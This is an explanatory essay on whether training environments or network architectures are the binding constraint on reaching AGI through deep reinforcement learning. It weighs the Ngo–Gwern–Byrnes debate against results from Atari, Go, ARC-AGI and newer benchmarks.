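# Are environments or architectures the binding constraint on reaching AGI with deep reinforcement learning?

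## The parts of a training run and what it means for one to be the constraint

Deep reinforcement learning trains a neural network by trial and error. The network acts in some setting and receives a score, and a learning procedure then adjusts the network to make high-scoring behaviour more likely. Programs trained this way have beaten the best human players at Go, and AI companies now use the method to turn language models into agents that write software and carry out long tasks. Some researchers expect it to lead to artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that can learn and do roughly the full range of intellectual tasks people can.

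In July 2020 the AI safety researcher Richard Ngo argued that training environments could delay AGI, because most of them may reward narrow skill. Most forecasts had dwelt on computing power and algorithms. The independent writer Gwern Branwen replied that a lack of environments had never held back progress at Go and the Atari video games. Steven Byrnes, a physicist who works on AI safety, thought that human text was already a good enough environment for GPT-3, OpenAI's new language model, but that the model had the wrong architecture. These claims are partly about different things, which is easier to see when the parts of a training run are considered separately.

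### The loop, in one Atari game

In Breakout the player slides a paddle along the bottom of the screen to bounce a ball into a wall of bricks, and each broken brick adds points. It was one of seven games on which Mnih, Kavukcuoglu and colleagues (2013), in *Playing Atari with Deep Reinforcement Learning*, trained a network that saw only the pixels. Nobody told it what a ball was. Each step of its training went like this:

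1. **State.** An emulator, a program that imitates the old console, produces a picture of the screen. A single still does not show which way the ball is travelling, so the network receives the last four pictures it saw, shrunk to 84 by 84 grey pixels.
2. **Action.** For every legal move the network computes a number, its estimate of the points still to come if it makes that move now. Usually it takes the move with the highest number. Sometimes it moves at random: always at the very start, and one time in ten after the first million frames. Without those random moves it might never stumble on anything better than its current habits.
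3. **Reward.** The emulator carries out the move and returns the change in score.
4. **Weight update.** The learning algorithm works out what the estimate should have been and shifts the network's weights, the adjustable numbers inside it, a little in that direction.

The network learns in the last step. The target for an estimate is y = r + γ × (the best estimate for the next state), where r is the reward just received and γ is a number below 1 that makes later points count for less. Suppose the ball breaks a brick, so r = 1, the best estimate for the next state is 4, and γ is 0.9. The target is 1 + 0.9 × 4 = 4.6. If the network's earlier estimate was 4.0, it was too low by 0.6, and the update reduces the square of that gap. Mnih and colleagues computed each update from 32 stored moments drawn at random from the most recent million frames, because consecutive frames are so alike that training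 the network on them in order can keep its estimates from settling.

After 10 million frames, the network averaged 168 points at Breakout. Random play averages 1.2, and an expert human player scored 31. At Seaquest, a submarine game that requires planning further ahead, the same network with the same settings scored 1,705, while the human scored 28,010.

### Five inputs

Five things went into that run. The *environment* is the world the learner acts in, including how that world responds to actions and scores success. Here it was an Atari 2600 game from the Arcade Learning Environment (ALE), a software suite that Bellemare, Naddaf and colleagues built to test learning agents (*The Arcade Learning Environment*, 2012). The suite offers up to 18 joystick actions, uses the change in score between frames as the reward, and can save and restore a game.

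The *architecture* is the structure of the network, which determines what it can compute and what it learns easily. The Breakout network had two layers of small filters, a layer of 256 units, and one output for each move. The filters sweep across the whole picture, which helps the network recognize a ball anywhere on the screen. This gives the network an *inductive bias*, a built-in tendency to learn some solutions more easily than others. The *learning algorithm* is the procedure that changes the weights, which here uses the targets and the shuffled memories. *Compute* is the processing power that the training run uses.

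The fifth input is the *prior*, what a model knows before reinforcement learning starts. Models had almost no prior in 2013, but a language model has a very large one from *pretraining*, in which it practises predicting the next word in Wikipedia articles, news stories and other documents, as Understanding AI's *Reinforcement learning, explained with a minimum of math and jargon* describes. The position paper *Beyond One-Size-Fits-All* calls such knowledge central to how people now develop deep reinforcement learning in general, including for robots.

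A common form of that later training is *reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards* (RLVR), in which the model attempts tasks whose answers a program can check. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) lists the usual tasks: mathematics, code that must pass tests, formal proofs, factual questions with an answer in a database, and games with a winner. The loop is the same as in Breakout. The state is the text so far, the action is the next piece of text, and the reward often arrives only at the end. *Context Bootstrapped Reinforcement Learning* (2026) explains that the weights don't change when every attempt at a problem fails, because the standard algorithm learns by comparing a group of attempts at the same problem.

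### Where the borders blur

None of these inputs is sharply defined. Barber and Denain interviewed 18 people who build environments for language models, for the research group Epoch AI, and found that they don't agree on what "environment" means. Barber and Denain themselves use *environment* for the tools and surroundings, such as a code repository with a terminal, and *task* for one problem inside it. A task consists of an instruction and a *grader* that scores the attempt. Older textbooks include the scoring in the environment. Under either definition, a failure to find good graders counts here as a shortage of environments.

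Self-play makes the environment harder to separate from the architecture. When a program learns backgammon by playing itself, its opponent is part of its environment, and the opponent improves whenever the program does. A better architecture therefore also produces a better environment. TD-Gammon, a program from the early 1990s, reached superhuman backgammon this way. Mnih and colleagues write that the same method did less well at chess, Go and checkers, and that some suspected backgammon's dice had helped by pushing the program into positions it would not have chosen. If so, the dice provided the exploration that came from the algorithm's random moves in Breakout.

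In a simulator, more compute also produces more data. An Atari console draws 60 frames a second, and the emulator that Bellemare and colleagues used reaches 6,000, so a full day of play takes under fifteen minutes. A researcher who needs more experience in Breakout can generate it by adding processors. Adding processors doesn't generate more experience in an environment that runs in real time, such as a laboratory bench.

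Researchers also adjust the training setup. During training, Mnih and colleagues counted every gain in points as +1 and every loss as −1, regardless of size. They also let the network act only on every fourth frame. In Space Invaders, this interval made the lasers invisible, so they used every third frame instead. Either change could be classed as part of the environment or part of the algorithm.

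The distinction that matters most to the 2020 argument is between environment and prior. GPT-3 learned by predicting text and never took an action in a game, but Ngo and Byrnes both treated its text as an environment, because a learner predicting text has a task and gets a score. On that reading, a prior is the result of an earlier training run, which had its own environment, architecture and compute.

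### What "binding" means

Write G for how far a system has got towards general intelligence. Then

G = f(environment, architecture, algorithm, compute, prior)

and the *binding constraint* is the input whose improvement, with the others held fixed, would bring the largest gain in G. For the comparison to be fair the improvements have to be of similar size, for instance whatever the same money or the same number of researcher-years would buy.

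The idea comes from economics. *Growth Diagnostics* (Hausmann, Rodrik and Velasco, 2005) proposed that the governments of poor countries look for the one obstacle whose removal would do the most for growth, rather than be handed long lists of reforms. It also warns that the worst distortion need not be the binding constraint. A country may tax foreign borrowing very heavily and gain almost nothing from stopping if its firms see nothing worth investing in. Similarly, a field may have very few environments and still gain little from new ones if its networks cannot learn what there is to learn from the existing ones.

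How the inputs combine matters as much as how scarce each one is. For example, environment quality E and architecture quality A might both start at 4 on an invented scale. If they are *substitutes*, more of one makes up for less of the other, and the result G could be (E + A)/2. If they are *complements*, each needs the other, and G could be 2EA/(E + A).

| E | A | G if substitutes | G if complements |
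|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 4 | 4 | 4 |
| 8 | 4 | 6 | 5.3 |
| 4 | 8 | 6 | 5.3 |
| 8 | 8 | 8 | 8 |
| 1,000 | 4 | 502 | just under 8 |

If environments and architecture are substitutes, a lab with no ideas about architecture can get as far as it likes by building more environments. But the lab hits a ceiling if they are complements. No supply of environments raises G to 8 while A stays at 4, so it is correct to call architecture the bottleneck. The table is symmetrical, so if E stays at 4, G stops at the same place however much the architecture improves. Both inputs are scarce, and it is equally correct to call environments the bottleneck.

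Memory is one example. A network that receives only the last four frames gains little from a task that depends on something shown an hour earlier. Extending the network's memory to an hour also helps little if the task is Breakout, where four frames are enough to beat an expert. Someone who changes only the task or only the memory will conclude that the change does not help much.

The constraint also changes over time. Once E has risen to 8 with A still at 4, doubling E again raises G from 5.3 to 6.4, while doubling A raises it to 8. So the claim that "environments are the bottleneck" applies to a particular period, which for Ngo was mainly the decades after 2020.

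A regression is unlikely to settle whether environments and architectures are substitutes or complements, because nobody knows how to count them, and even for inputs as countable as chips and staff the answer can depend on the unit of measurement. Whitfill and Wu (2025), in *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?*, estimated the elasticity of substitution between research compute and researchers at OpenAI, DeepMind, Anthropic and DeepSeek. This elasticity is above 1 for substitutes and below 1 for complements (the right-hand column of the table has an elasticity of one half). When they measured compute as raw processing power, they got 2.58, which makes the two inputs strong substitutes. When they used the same 27 data points but measured compute as the number of experiments a lab could run at close to the size of its largest models, they got −0.10, which is in effect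 zero and makes the inputs almost perfect complements.

Practitioners of growth diagnostics ran into a related problem. *Rethinking the growth diagnostics framework* (2016), a post on the Inter-American Development Bank's blog, argues that the method seldom yields priorities because almost anything turns out to be a major constraint in some context. We would expect this if many inputs were complements. In reinforcement learning, researchers can at least run an experiment that changes one input and holds the rest fixed.

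The results of such experiments can still be ambiguous. Yao, Zeng and colleagues note in *Tailored Primitive Initialization is the Secret Key to Reinforcement Learning* that some language models improve quickly with a little reinforcement learning, while others need a great deal of training data for similar gains. This could mean that the two are substitutes, so a model with a good prior needs less practice, or that they are complements, so practice helps only when a model already has a good prior.

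### A score and general intelligence

So far G has stood for general intelligence, which nobody measures directly. Researchers instead measure a score S in a particular environment, and the binding constraint on S can differ from the binding constraint on G.

The essay *EfficientZero* describes an agent of that name that learned 26 Atari games from about two hours of play each and reached 116% of the median human score. The best earlier method had reached about 41% on the same games with the same amount of play. The improvement came from a better algorithm, so for S, on those games, the algorithm had been a serious constraint. The comparison can't show whether environments were also a constraint, because it holds them fixed. Measuring progress by Atari score will almost certainly hide a shortage of environments, unless practice in other environments would have raised that score.

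Whether a higher S brings a higher G is a separate question. François Chollet's *On the Measure of Intelligence* (2019) argues that anyone who knows the test in advance can make a system skilled at it by building in knowledge or generating unlimited practice, and that neither method necessarily makes the system better at unfamiliar problems. Bellemare and colleagues were aware of this when they introduced the Atari suite. They tuned their methods on five games, reported results on fifty others, and called competence across Atari a stepping stone to general competence.

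Scores on Chollet's own tests, the ARC-AGI series, can change a lot while the test stays the same. ARC-AGI-3 places an agent in small grid games with no stated rules or goal. *Frontier Models with Our Harness Achieve ~99% on ARC-AGI-3 Public* (Zeng, Wang and colleagues, 2026) reports that the best verified score on its semi-private games rose from 0.51% in March 2026 to 7.78% in July. ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* reports 62.7% in September. That last score depends on the harness, the software that feeds a model observations and keeps its notes, which is on nobody's list of five inputs. The same model scored 99.9% when OpenAI's harness replaced the standard one, according to *Astra's AGI score came from a harness, not the model* (Constantin, 2026). In *No Silver Bullets for Top-Ranked ARC-AGI-2 & 3 Agents*, Frieder (2026) credits many complementary choices, rather than any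 single component, for a competition entry that scored 75.56 on the public leaderboard.

Measuring G requires a definition, and there are several. *A Definition of AGI*, by Hendrycks, Song and colleagues, sets the standard at the versatility and proficiency of a well-educated adult and splits it into ten equally weighted abilities. GPT-4 scored 27% and GPT-5 scored 57%, with the largest gap in long-term memory. *Measuring Progress Toward AGI*, by Burnell, Yamamori and colleagues (2026), also uses ten abilities but prefers a profile of scores to a total. It wants the test items kept private, because success on items a system has already seen is weak evidence of general intelligence. An older definition, from Shane Legg and Marcus Hutter, describes intelligence as the ability to "achieve goals in a wide range of environments". *AI Must Embrace Specialization via Superhuman Adaptable Intelligence*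 (2026) objects that their range includes every computable environment, which no real system could cover.

A record score at Breakout counts for very little under any of these definitions. Gwern's evidence from Go and Atari is about S, while Ngo's worry is about G, so Ngo could accept all of Gwern's examples and still have the same worry. Byrnes was also talking about G, so he and Ngo really do disagree about the shape of f.

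## Why progress at Go and Atari was not held back by environments

In a comment on Ngo's post *Environments as a bottleneck in AGI development*, Gwern argued from several examples that environments were not what held back progress. Nobody failed at Go because they lacked a program that implemented the rules. Researchers who couldn't get an agent to beat all 57 Atari games, or couldn't get one network to play them all, would have gained nothing from having 526 games. Agents did badly at Procgen, OpenAI's suite of games with computer-generated levels, and Gwern did not think more levels would fix that, though his own essay *The Scaling Hypothesis* notes that Procgen agents begin to cope with unseen levels only after training on thousands of levels. OpenAI Universe had more than enough tasks and still failed. Scraping text was not the hard part of making GPT-3, since OpenAI stopped training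 the model before it had processed all its text even once.

He allows one partial exception. A new dataset sometimes makes better performance possible, as it did in 2012, when deep networks gained prominence through their results on ImageNet, a collection of over a million labelled photographs. But he says that once researchers have got all they can out of one dataset, a harder one is usually available, such as JFT-300M, Google's collection of 300 million images. The exception is more significant than he suggests. Convolutional networks were more than twenty years old by 2012, and ImageNet, along with faster chips, was a large part of why people finally discovered how well they worked.

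Gwern also points out that Bellemare and colleagues chose the Atari games haphazardly. They started from the 381 titles then on Wikipedia and kept the 123 that had their own page, had a single-player mode, ran in the emulator, and were neither prototypes nor adult-themed. Then they drew 50 at random. Gwern counts 73 left over, and adding a game took little more than writing code for how it keeps score and when it ends. The games already in the suite also came in many variants. *Revisiting the Arcade Learning Environment* (2017) lists 12 modes and 2 difficulty settings for Breakout, and 33 modes and 2 difficulty settings for Asteroids. Researchers could have used these extra games and variants if they had been short of Atari environments. Gwern doubts that adding games in 2013 would have been a better use of anyone's time than debugging the software that ran neural networks on graphics chips.

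### Go, with the rules unchanged

The rules of Go stayed the same while programs from the AI company DeepMind got better at playing it. AlphaGo beat the European champion Fan Hui in October 2015 and Lee Sedol, the winner of 18 international titles, in March 2016. Its successor, AlphaGo Zero, then won 100 games to 0 against the version that had beaten Lee.

The original AlphaGo had one network that proposed moves, trained at first to imitate human experts, and another that estimated who was winning. A tree search, which looks ahead through possible sequences of moves, used both. DeepMind (2017) lists what changed in AlphaGo Zero. One network replaced the two, its input was only the stones on the board, and the search no longer played out fast random games to judge a position. It also learned without any human games. Silver, Schrittwieser and colleagues, in *Mastering the Game of Go without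 Human Knowledge*, describe the new training loop:

1. The program plays itself, running a search of 1,600 simulations before every move. The search usually finds better moves than the network would pick alone.
2. The learning algorithm adjusts the network to predict the moves that the search preferred and the eventual winner.
3. The improved network guides the next round of searches, which are therefore stronger, and the loop repeats.

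Silver and colleagues rated the programs on the Elo scale, where a player with a 200-point lead wins about 75% of games. The version of AlphaGo that beat Fan Hui scored 3,144, the one that beat Lee Sedol scored 3,739, and the final AlphaGo Zero scored 5,185.

To measure the effect of architecture, Silver and colleagues trained four networks on the same fixed set of stored games. Two had AlphaGo's older convolutional structure. The other two were residual networks, in which each block of layers adds a correction to its input, making deep networks easier to train. Within each pair, one version used separate networks for choosing moves and judging positions, and the other combined them. Switching from convolutional to residual networks added over 600 Elo points, and combining the two networks added around another 600. A 600-point lead means winning roughly 97% of games. Part of the gain from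 combining came from saving compute, because one network runs faster than two. But Silver and colleagues think it mattered more that training one network for both tasks pushes it towards a representation that serves both.

The 1,200 points from architecture can't be treated as a share of the 1,446 points between the program that beat Lee and AlphaGo Zero. The final AlphaGo Zero had 40 residual blocks and trained for 40 days, while the stored games came from a version with 20 blocks after three days of training. The old architecture might also never have produced such good games to learn from.

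Compute mattered too. AlphaGo Zero's network had an Elo rating of 3,055 without search, and five seconds of search per move added more than 2,000 points. The 40-day training run produced 29 million games of self-play. Training the program took about half as much compute as training GPT-3, according to an estimate Gwern quotes in *The Scaling Hypothesis*.

Human knowledge mattered less in Go than many people would have guessed. AlphaGo Master had a similar algorithm and architecture to AlphaGo Zero, but also used human games and hand-built features. It reached an Elo rating of 4,858 and lost to AlphaGo Zero by 89 games to 11.

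As in backgammon, the opponent is part of the environment. Silver and colleagues trained a network with AlphaGo Zero's architecture to predict the moves of human experts. It became better at predicting those moves than the self-taught network, yet the self-taught player was beating it within 24 hours. The two networks differed in learning method as well as in the games they learned from, so the comparison doesn't show exactly how much good opponents helped. Still, AlphaGo Zero had an opponent of the right strength at every stage without anyone having to build one, and few tasks outside two-player games provide that. Gwern is right that Go had no shortage of environments, but Go is close to the most favorable example for his argument.

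DeepMind's later program MuZero needed even less from the simulator than AlphaGo Zero did. A search has to know what each imagined move would lead to, and AlphaGo Zero got this from the rules. MuZero instead learned a model of the game that predicts only what the search uses: the reward, the best next move and the likely outcome. *Mastering Atari, Go, Chess and Shogi by Planning with a Learned Model* (Schrittwieser, Antonoglou et al., 2019) reports that MuZero slightly exceeded AlphaZero at Go, although AlphaZero had the rules and a larger network (20 residual blocks against 16). MuZero still played its training games in a real simulator, but it didn't need one to plan its moves.

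### Atari, from 39 days of play to two hours

The network that learned Breakout is known as DQN, for deep Q-network. Researchers have since replaced nearly everything about it except the games. They usually report scores on a scale where 0% is random play and 100% is a human tester:

score = (agent − random) / (human − random)

The table converts training frames into playing time at the console's 60 frames a second.

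| Agent | Main changes | Result | Playing time per game |
|---|---|---|---|
| DQN | Learns from pixels with a convolutional network | Median of 96% on 26 games | 39 days |
| R2D2 | Memory, and many copies playing in parallel | Above human on 52 of 57 | 20 years |
| MuZero | Search with a learned model | Above human on 51 of 57 | 11 years |
| Agent57 | Rewards for novelty, adjusted to each game | Above human on 57 of 57 | Up to 41 years |
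| MEME | Faster and more stable learning from Agent57's design | Above human on 57 of 57 | Up to 75 days |
| EfficientZero | MuZero with a better-trained model | Median of 109% on 26 games | 2 hours |

A good part of the success credited to deep learning in DQN came from an assumption built into its architecture, that an object is the same wherever it appears on the screen. In *State of the Art Control of Atari Games Using Shallow Reinforcement Learning*, Liang, Machado and colleagues (2015) tried to match DQN's results without a deep network by hand-coding its architectural biases into the features given to a simple linear learner. Machado (2016) explains the steps in *The Success of DQN in Shallow RL*. Earlier features recorded which colours appeared in which tile of the screen, so an agent had to learn separately for every tile that a missile above its ship is dangerous. The new features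 first recorded where colours were relative to each other, then how those positions changed between two screens, and finally grouped neighbouring pixels of one colour into objects. The linear learner beat DQN on 21 of 49 games and was statistically level with it on three more.

#### Montezuma's Revenge and Skiing

Average Atari scores rose quickly after DQN, but scores on the games where agents did worst hardly improved. In the post announcing Agent57, Puigdomènech, Piot and colleagues (2020) name four games on which every earlier deep reinforcement learning agent had consistently failed: Montezuma's Revenge, Pitfall, Solaris and Skiing. Bellemare and colleagues had already singled out Montezuma's Revenge in 2012 as needing planning far beyond the methods of the day.

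Exploration is hard in Montezuma's Revenge because an agent may need hundreds of correct moves before its first point, and one that explores by pressing random buttons almost never makes them. In Skiing, the reward comes only at the end of the run, when the game adds five seconds for each missed gate, so the agent has to work out which of its early moves added time.

Puigdomènech Badia, Piot and colleagues (2020), in *Agent57*, dealt with both problems by changing the agent. It learns from a total reward

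r = r_game + β × r_novelty

where r_novelty is a bonus that the agent computes for itself when it reaches a situation unlike those it remembers. A large β makes an explorer, and β = 0 makes a player that cares only about points. Agent57 learns 32 such policies at once, each with its own β and its own γ, the discount on later points. Before each game a controller picks one of them, based mostly on which have scored well recently.

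Choosing a higher discount factor, γ, solved Skiing. At γ = 0.99, a reward a thousand moves away has a weight of 0.99^1000, or about 0.00004, so the penalty at the finish counts for almost nothing at the first gate. At γ = 0.9999, its weight is about 0.90. R2D2 could also pass the human score in Skiing with that setting, but using it on every game made learning unstable. The controller instead chooses a suitable γ for each game.

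Agent57 also changes the architecture, using separate networks to estimate future points and future novelty because the two can differ enormously in size. Puigdomènech Badia and colleagues tested this in a toy environment, a room of 15 by 15 squares that was empty except for one coin. Taking the coin ended the episode, so an agent seeking points should head straight for it and an agent seeking novelty should avoid it. With a single network, the points-seeking agent did worse as the novelty bonus grew, but with two it was far more robust. On ten difficult Atari games, going back to one network lowered Agent57's performance by more than 20 percentage points, while adding the controller to R2D2 raised R2D2's by nearly 20.

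Agent57 needed a lot of experience. It passed the human score on 51 games within 5 billion frames, but took 78 billion to pass it on Skiing. Those 78 billion frames are the 41 years in the table, and collecting them was possible only because many fast emulators ran at once. Gwern's comment that compute is data in reinforcement learning is right in this case.

#### The same games with far less play

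Two years later, *Human-level Atari 200x faster* (Kapturowski, Campos and colleagues, 2022) cut the 78 billion frames to 390 million with an agent called MEME. MEME used a deeper network, but when the researchers removed its improvements one at a time, the largest drop in performance came from removing a change to the learning algorithm. DQN and its descendants usually compute their training targets with an old copy of the network, refreshed periodically, because targets that change with every update tend to make learning unstable. But using an old copy also slows the spread of information about rare rewards. MEME computes targets with the current network, and skips an update when the network's estimate is already far from the old copy's and the update would move it further away.

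EfficientZero attacked the same waste from MuZero's side. Ye, Liu and colleagues (2021), in *Mastering Atari Games with Limited Data*, gave their agent two hours of play per game and, by their main results table, reached a median of 109.0% (their text also contains the 116% quoted earlier). MuZero itself managed only 22.7% with the same two hours. They made three changes:

- The model learns to predict a representation of the next screen as well as rewards, values and moves. A screen contains hundreds of numbers to learn from and a reward only one. Removing this change cut the median from 109% to 34%.
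- The model predicts the total reward over the next few steps, without having to say at which exact step each point will arrive. Without this the median was 55%.
- When old games supply the training data, the agent uses fewer of their recorded rewards and re-estimates the rest with its current model. Without this the median was 84%.

The games and the amount of play are the same in each of these comparisons, so almost all of the gain comes from the algorithm. However, predicting the total reward also needed an extra recurrent layer, and re-estimating old games takes extra compute.

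The averages are somewhat suspect. EfficientZero's mean over 26 games was 194%, and more than a quarter of that came from Breakout, where it scored 414.1 against 30.5 for the human and 1.7 for random play, or about 1,430% ((414.1 − 1.7) / (30.5 − 1.7)). It beat the human on 14 of the 26 games, and at Private Eye it scored 97 against the human's 69,571. The 26 games also leave out Montezuma's Revenge. Kapturowski and colleagues complain that such tight budgets reward researchers for concentrating on games where exploration is easy.

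#### What did the work

At Go, the best-measured gains came from network structure and search. On Atari after DQN, most came from the learning algorithm, with compute used to generate the experience it learned from. One experiment by Schrittwieser and colleagues separates these inputs unusually well. On Ms. Pac-Man, they trained a network nearly identical to MuZero's with R2D2's learning objective and no search. It learned much more slowly than MuZero and settled at a far lower score. This record supports Gwern well, but it gives weaker support to Byrnes's claim that architecture is the missing piece, because much of the progress came from better ways of training similar networks.

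Gwern's claim holds for the number of games, but is shakier for how the tasks inside them were set up. In *Playing Atari Games with Deep Reinforcement Learning and Human Checkpoint Replay*, Hosu and Rebedea (2016) started an agent's training games from positions that human players had reached, instead of always from the beginning. The agent scored substantially higher than earlier learning methods on Montezuma's Revenge and Private Eye. The starting position is part of the task, so this change made a better environment out of the same game. Montezuma's Revenge lacked feedback along the way, and either a better environment or a better algorithm, such as Agent57 with its novelty bonus, could supply some of it.

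### Why OpenAI Universe failed

Universe is the most interesting item on Gwern's list because it offered what someone who thinks environments are the binding constraint would have asked for. OpenAI released it in December 2016 with more than a thousand games, websites and other programs. An agent saw the screen and used a virtual keyboard and mouse, much as a person would. Within about two years, OpenAI had dropped it in favour of Gym Retro, a collection of old console games that run in emulators.

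One problem was that the agents lacked prior knowledge. Andrej Karpathy, who worked on the project's agents for web pages, told the interviewer Dwarkesh Patel in October 2025 that the work had come far too early. An agent that starts by pressing keys and clicking at random hardly ever gets a reward, so it has nothing to learn from. Suppose a web form needs five correct clicks in a row and a random click is right one time in a hundred. The agent will succeed about once in 10 billion attempts, which would take about 1,600 years at five seconds each. A person succeeds on the first try because they can read the button labeled "Submit". Karpathy argued that the networks of 2016 had no such knowledge, and that today's computer-using agents work because developers build them on top of language models.

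Universe was also poorly engineered for training. Its programs ran in real time over a remote-desktop connection, so a game carried on while the agent was computing its move, and connection delays changed the effect of an action. Universe had to read many scores off the screen with image recognition. An Atari emulator waits for the agent to act and reports the exact score.

Gwern is right that Universe did not fail for lack of tasks, but that doesn't mean its environments were adequate. Universe had a thousand tasks, but a network starting from nothing could learn from hardly any of them, partly because of the network and partly because of Universe itself. The number of tasks is therefore a bad measure of the supply of environments, whether it is used to argue that there are plenty or too few.

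### Ngo's reply

Ngo didn't dispute the examples, but he answered that progress on existing environments isn't very useful evidence, because the question is whether the field could get much closer to AGI with environments better suited to producing it. He said his post was mainly about the coming decades and conceded that the claim that environments were *already* a bottleneck in 2020 seemed much weaker to him.

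The reply is correct, because Gwern's examples concern S, the score in one environment, and Ngo was asking about G. S rose enormously at Go and Atari while the environment stayed the same, so Gwern's conclusion about those games follows. But it does not follow that better environments would have done little for G. Testing that would require training the same system with the same compute in different environments and comparing how general the resulting versions are. The comparisons between AlphaGo and AlphaGo Zero, and between DQN and Agent57, do not do this.

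Steady progress from architecture is also consistent with environments being a constraint. In the invented example where the two are complements, doubling either one alone raises G by the same amount. Someone who varies only the architecture sees G improve each time and can't tell that doubling the environments would have helped as much.

Go and Atari are also a biased sample, because researchers chose them partly for their fast, exact, nearly free simulators. Schrittwieser and colleagues note at the start of their paper that planning methods need a simulator, which keeps them out of robotics and industrial control. We should therefore expect to find no shortage of environments in Go, even if other domains have one.

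Part of Gwern's broader argument survives. Methods invented for old environments often work in new ones. MuZero, for example, used one algorithm for Go, chess, shogi and 57 Atari games. As Gwern pointed out, researchers in 2020 also had plenty of environments that nobody had solved. Adding more of the same kind would have been pointless, so anyone who calls environments the bottleneck has to mean a different kind, and ideally say which. Ngo suggested going through GPT-3's training text and carefully marking what counts as good reasoning and what doesn't.

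A general method does not necessarily produce a general agent, though. MIT Technology Review pointed out that Agent57 has to train afresh for each game and cannot learn to play several at once. The same was true of MEME two years later. Ngo worries about what a trained network can do outside its training, and the Atari results, if anything, support that worry.

In his comment, Gwern wonders how the history of deep reinforcement learning would have changed if the random draw of Atari games had come out differently, or if Pitfall and Montezuma's Revenge had been left out. Researchers spent years on novelty bonuses in large part because those two games were in the suite and nobody could score on them. If leaving them out could have delayed a general technique for exploration, then the choice of environments steered the research even though the number of environments did not constrain it.

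Ngo also imagined giving the field 10,000 times more compute and algorithms from ten years in the future. If nobody would know what to train with them to bring AGI much nearer, Ngo argued, environments will become a bottleneck unless someone works on them first. Gwern had considered almost the same scenario, but found it hard to believe that researchers would have so much compute that their main problem was finding tasks hard enough to use it on. No one has that much spare compute in 2026. But Barber and Denain's interviews show that building tasks for language models is now a job, so the field has moved closer to the situation Ngo described than Gwern seems to have expected.

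### After Go and StarCraft

Another of Ngo's reasons for thinking that better environments would matter was that the field was running out of headline challenges like Go and StarCraft. By 2019, programs had reached the level of top human players at both. Ngo later observed in *Ngo's view on alignment difficulty* that several such grand challenges were solved by systems far less general than people had thought necessary.

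Taken literally, the remark about running out has held up poorly, because people have been good at inventing harder tests. In November 2024, Epoch AI released FrontierMath, several hundred unpublished mathematics problems with answers that a program can check. At the time, no model solved more than 2% of them. In *Remote Labor Index* (October 2025), Mazeika and colleagues gave AI agents real freelance projects that clients had paid for, and counted how often the result was at least as good as the professional's. The best agent met that standard on 2.5% of the projects.

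However, these tests are quickly becoming less challenging. Go was a challenge for decades, while FrontierMath lasted about two years. Benjamin Todd reports in *AI wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it* (October 2026) that models had reached 94% on FrontierMath by September 2026. Todd, who had been more bullish than most forecasters, had predicted 32% for the end of the year. *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (Anthropic, November 2026) reports Remote Labor Index scores of 41.3% for Claude Fable 5.2 and about 21% for both Claude Opus 5.5 and OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra.

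Does a new hard test relieve a shortage of *training* environments? Go did both jobs, and this made it easy to treat them as one. A test only has to tell strong systems from weak ones, and a few hundred problems will do. Training needs many more tasks, cheap grading, and above all a suitable *pass rate*, the share of a model's attempts at a task that succeed. The usual algorithm for language models learns nothing from a group of attempts that all fail, and it learns nothing when all of them succeed either. For n attempts at a pass rate of p, the chance of a wasted group is

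pⁿ + (1 − p)ⁿ

With eight attempts per problem, 85% of groups are wasted at a pass rate of 2%, less than 1% at 50%, and 61% at 94%. Real problems vary in difficulty, so the average pass rate is only a rough guide. By this measure, FrontierMath would have been poor for training when it was new, would be fairly poor now, and would have been most useful somewhere in between. Self-play at Go automatically keeps the win rate near 50%, because the opponent is always about as good as the player.

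The Remote Labor Index currently has a better pass rate for training, but its grading is slow. If a person takes ten minutes to judge one finished project, judging 100,000 attempts takes about eight working years. A rich lab could hire enough judges, but it couldn't train at anything like the speed of AlphaGo Zero, which finished 4.9 million games in its first three days, with the rules of Go immediately determining each result. Training on either set of tasks would also give the lab only a modest number of exercises, and it could no longer use that set as a good test.

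## Whether most environments reward general intelligence or narrow skill

Ngo is concerned with what a network becomes when it trains in a given environment, and he splits this into two questions. The first is how much better an AGI would do there than a narrower system of the same type. The second is how straightforward the path is from an untrained network to the AGI. Picking a task because it seems to demand intelligence addresses the first question, but training can still fail to produce an AGI if the path to it is not straightforward.

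### A downhill path that training misses

*Loss* measures how badly a network does at its task. Researchers often picture it as height in a landscape where each position is one setting of the weights. Gradient descent, the usual method for adjusting weights, moves in the steepest downhill direction, using only the slope at the current position.

Suppose a network can improve at an invented game either by learning tricks that work only in that game or by developing general reasoning. The table shows its loss for each combination of the two.

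| General reasoning | No tricks | 1 trick | 2 tricks | 3 tricks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 10 | 7 | 5 | 4 |
| A little | 9 | 8 | 6 | 5 |
| A lot | 6 | 7 | 7 | 6 |
| Full | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 |

Training starts at the top left of the grid and moves one square at a time, always to the neighbour with the lowest loss. The first trick lowers the loss to 7, while a little reasoning lowers it only to 9, so the network learns the trick. Two more tricks lower the loss to 4, where training stops because both neighbouring squares have a loss of 5. Partly developed reasoning only interferes with a network that already relies on tricks. Training therefore never reaches the AGI at the bottom left, which has a loss of 1.

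One path to the AGI went downhill all the way, through 10, 9, 6 and 1, but training missed it because its first step was less steep than the alternative. Rohin Shah, an AI safety researcher who summarized Ngo's post, pointed out that training might therefore hardly ever find AGI, even if it were the best solution in most environments.

Small changes to the example would keep training out of the dead end. In a better environment, where the game kept changing its levels so that the first trick brought the loss down only to 9.5, the first step would go towards reasoning and training would end at 1. In the original game, a network that had learned a little reasoning in pretraining would also end at 1, and an algorithm that could see the whole table would go straight there. Ngo acknowledges that the hills wouldn't matter with a perfect optimiser. He assumes methods fairly close to today's gradient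 descent, and networks without strong built-in biases, which he bases on Rich Sutton's "bitter lesson" that general methods tend to beat hand-built knowledge. A real network has billions of weights, which give it many more ways out of a dead end than this table has, and nobody knows how often real training gets stuck like this.

### Easy paths and hard paths

Ngo uses *easy paths hypothesis* for the view that in many environments an AGI would do far better than any narrower system, and ordinary training would produce one. On the *hard paths hypothesis*, such environments are rare, even among complicated ones that combine many separate tasks. Most would leave a network stuck with specialised skills unless they had particular features, which people have speculated might include other learning agents, realistic simulation or certain kinds of human feedback. The two hypotheses are ends of a spectrum.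 Ngo said he was very uncertain where the truth lies, and claimed only that the hard paths hypothesis was plausible enough to take seriously.

His main evidence is the history of AI. People once considered chess a pinnacle of human reasoning, but the program that mastered it was useless for almost anything else. Go needed a more flexible learning algorithm, but the trained agent could still only play Go, and the same was true of StarCraft.

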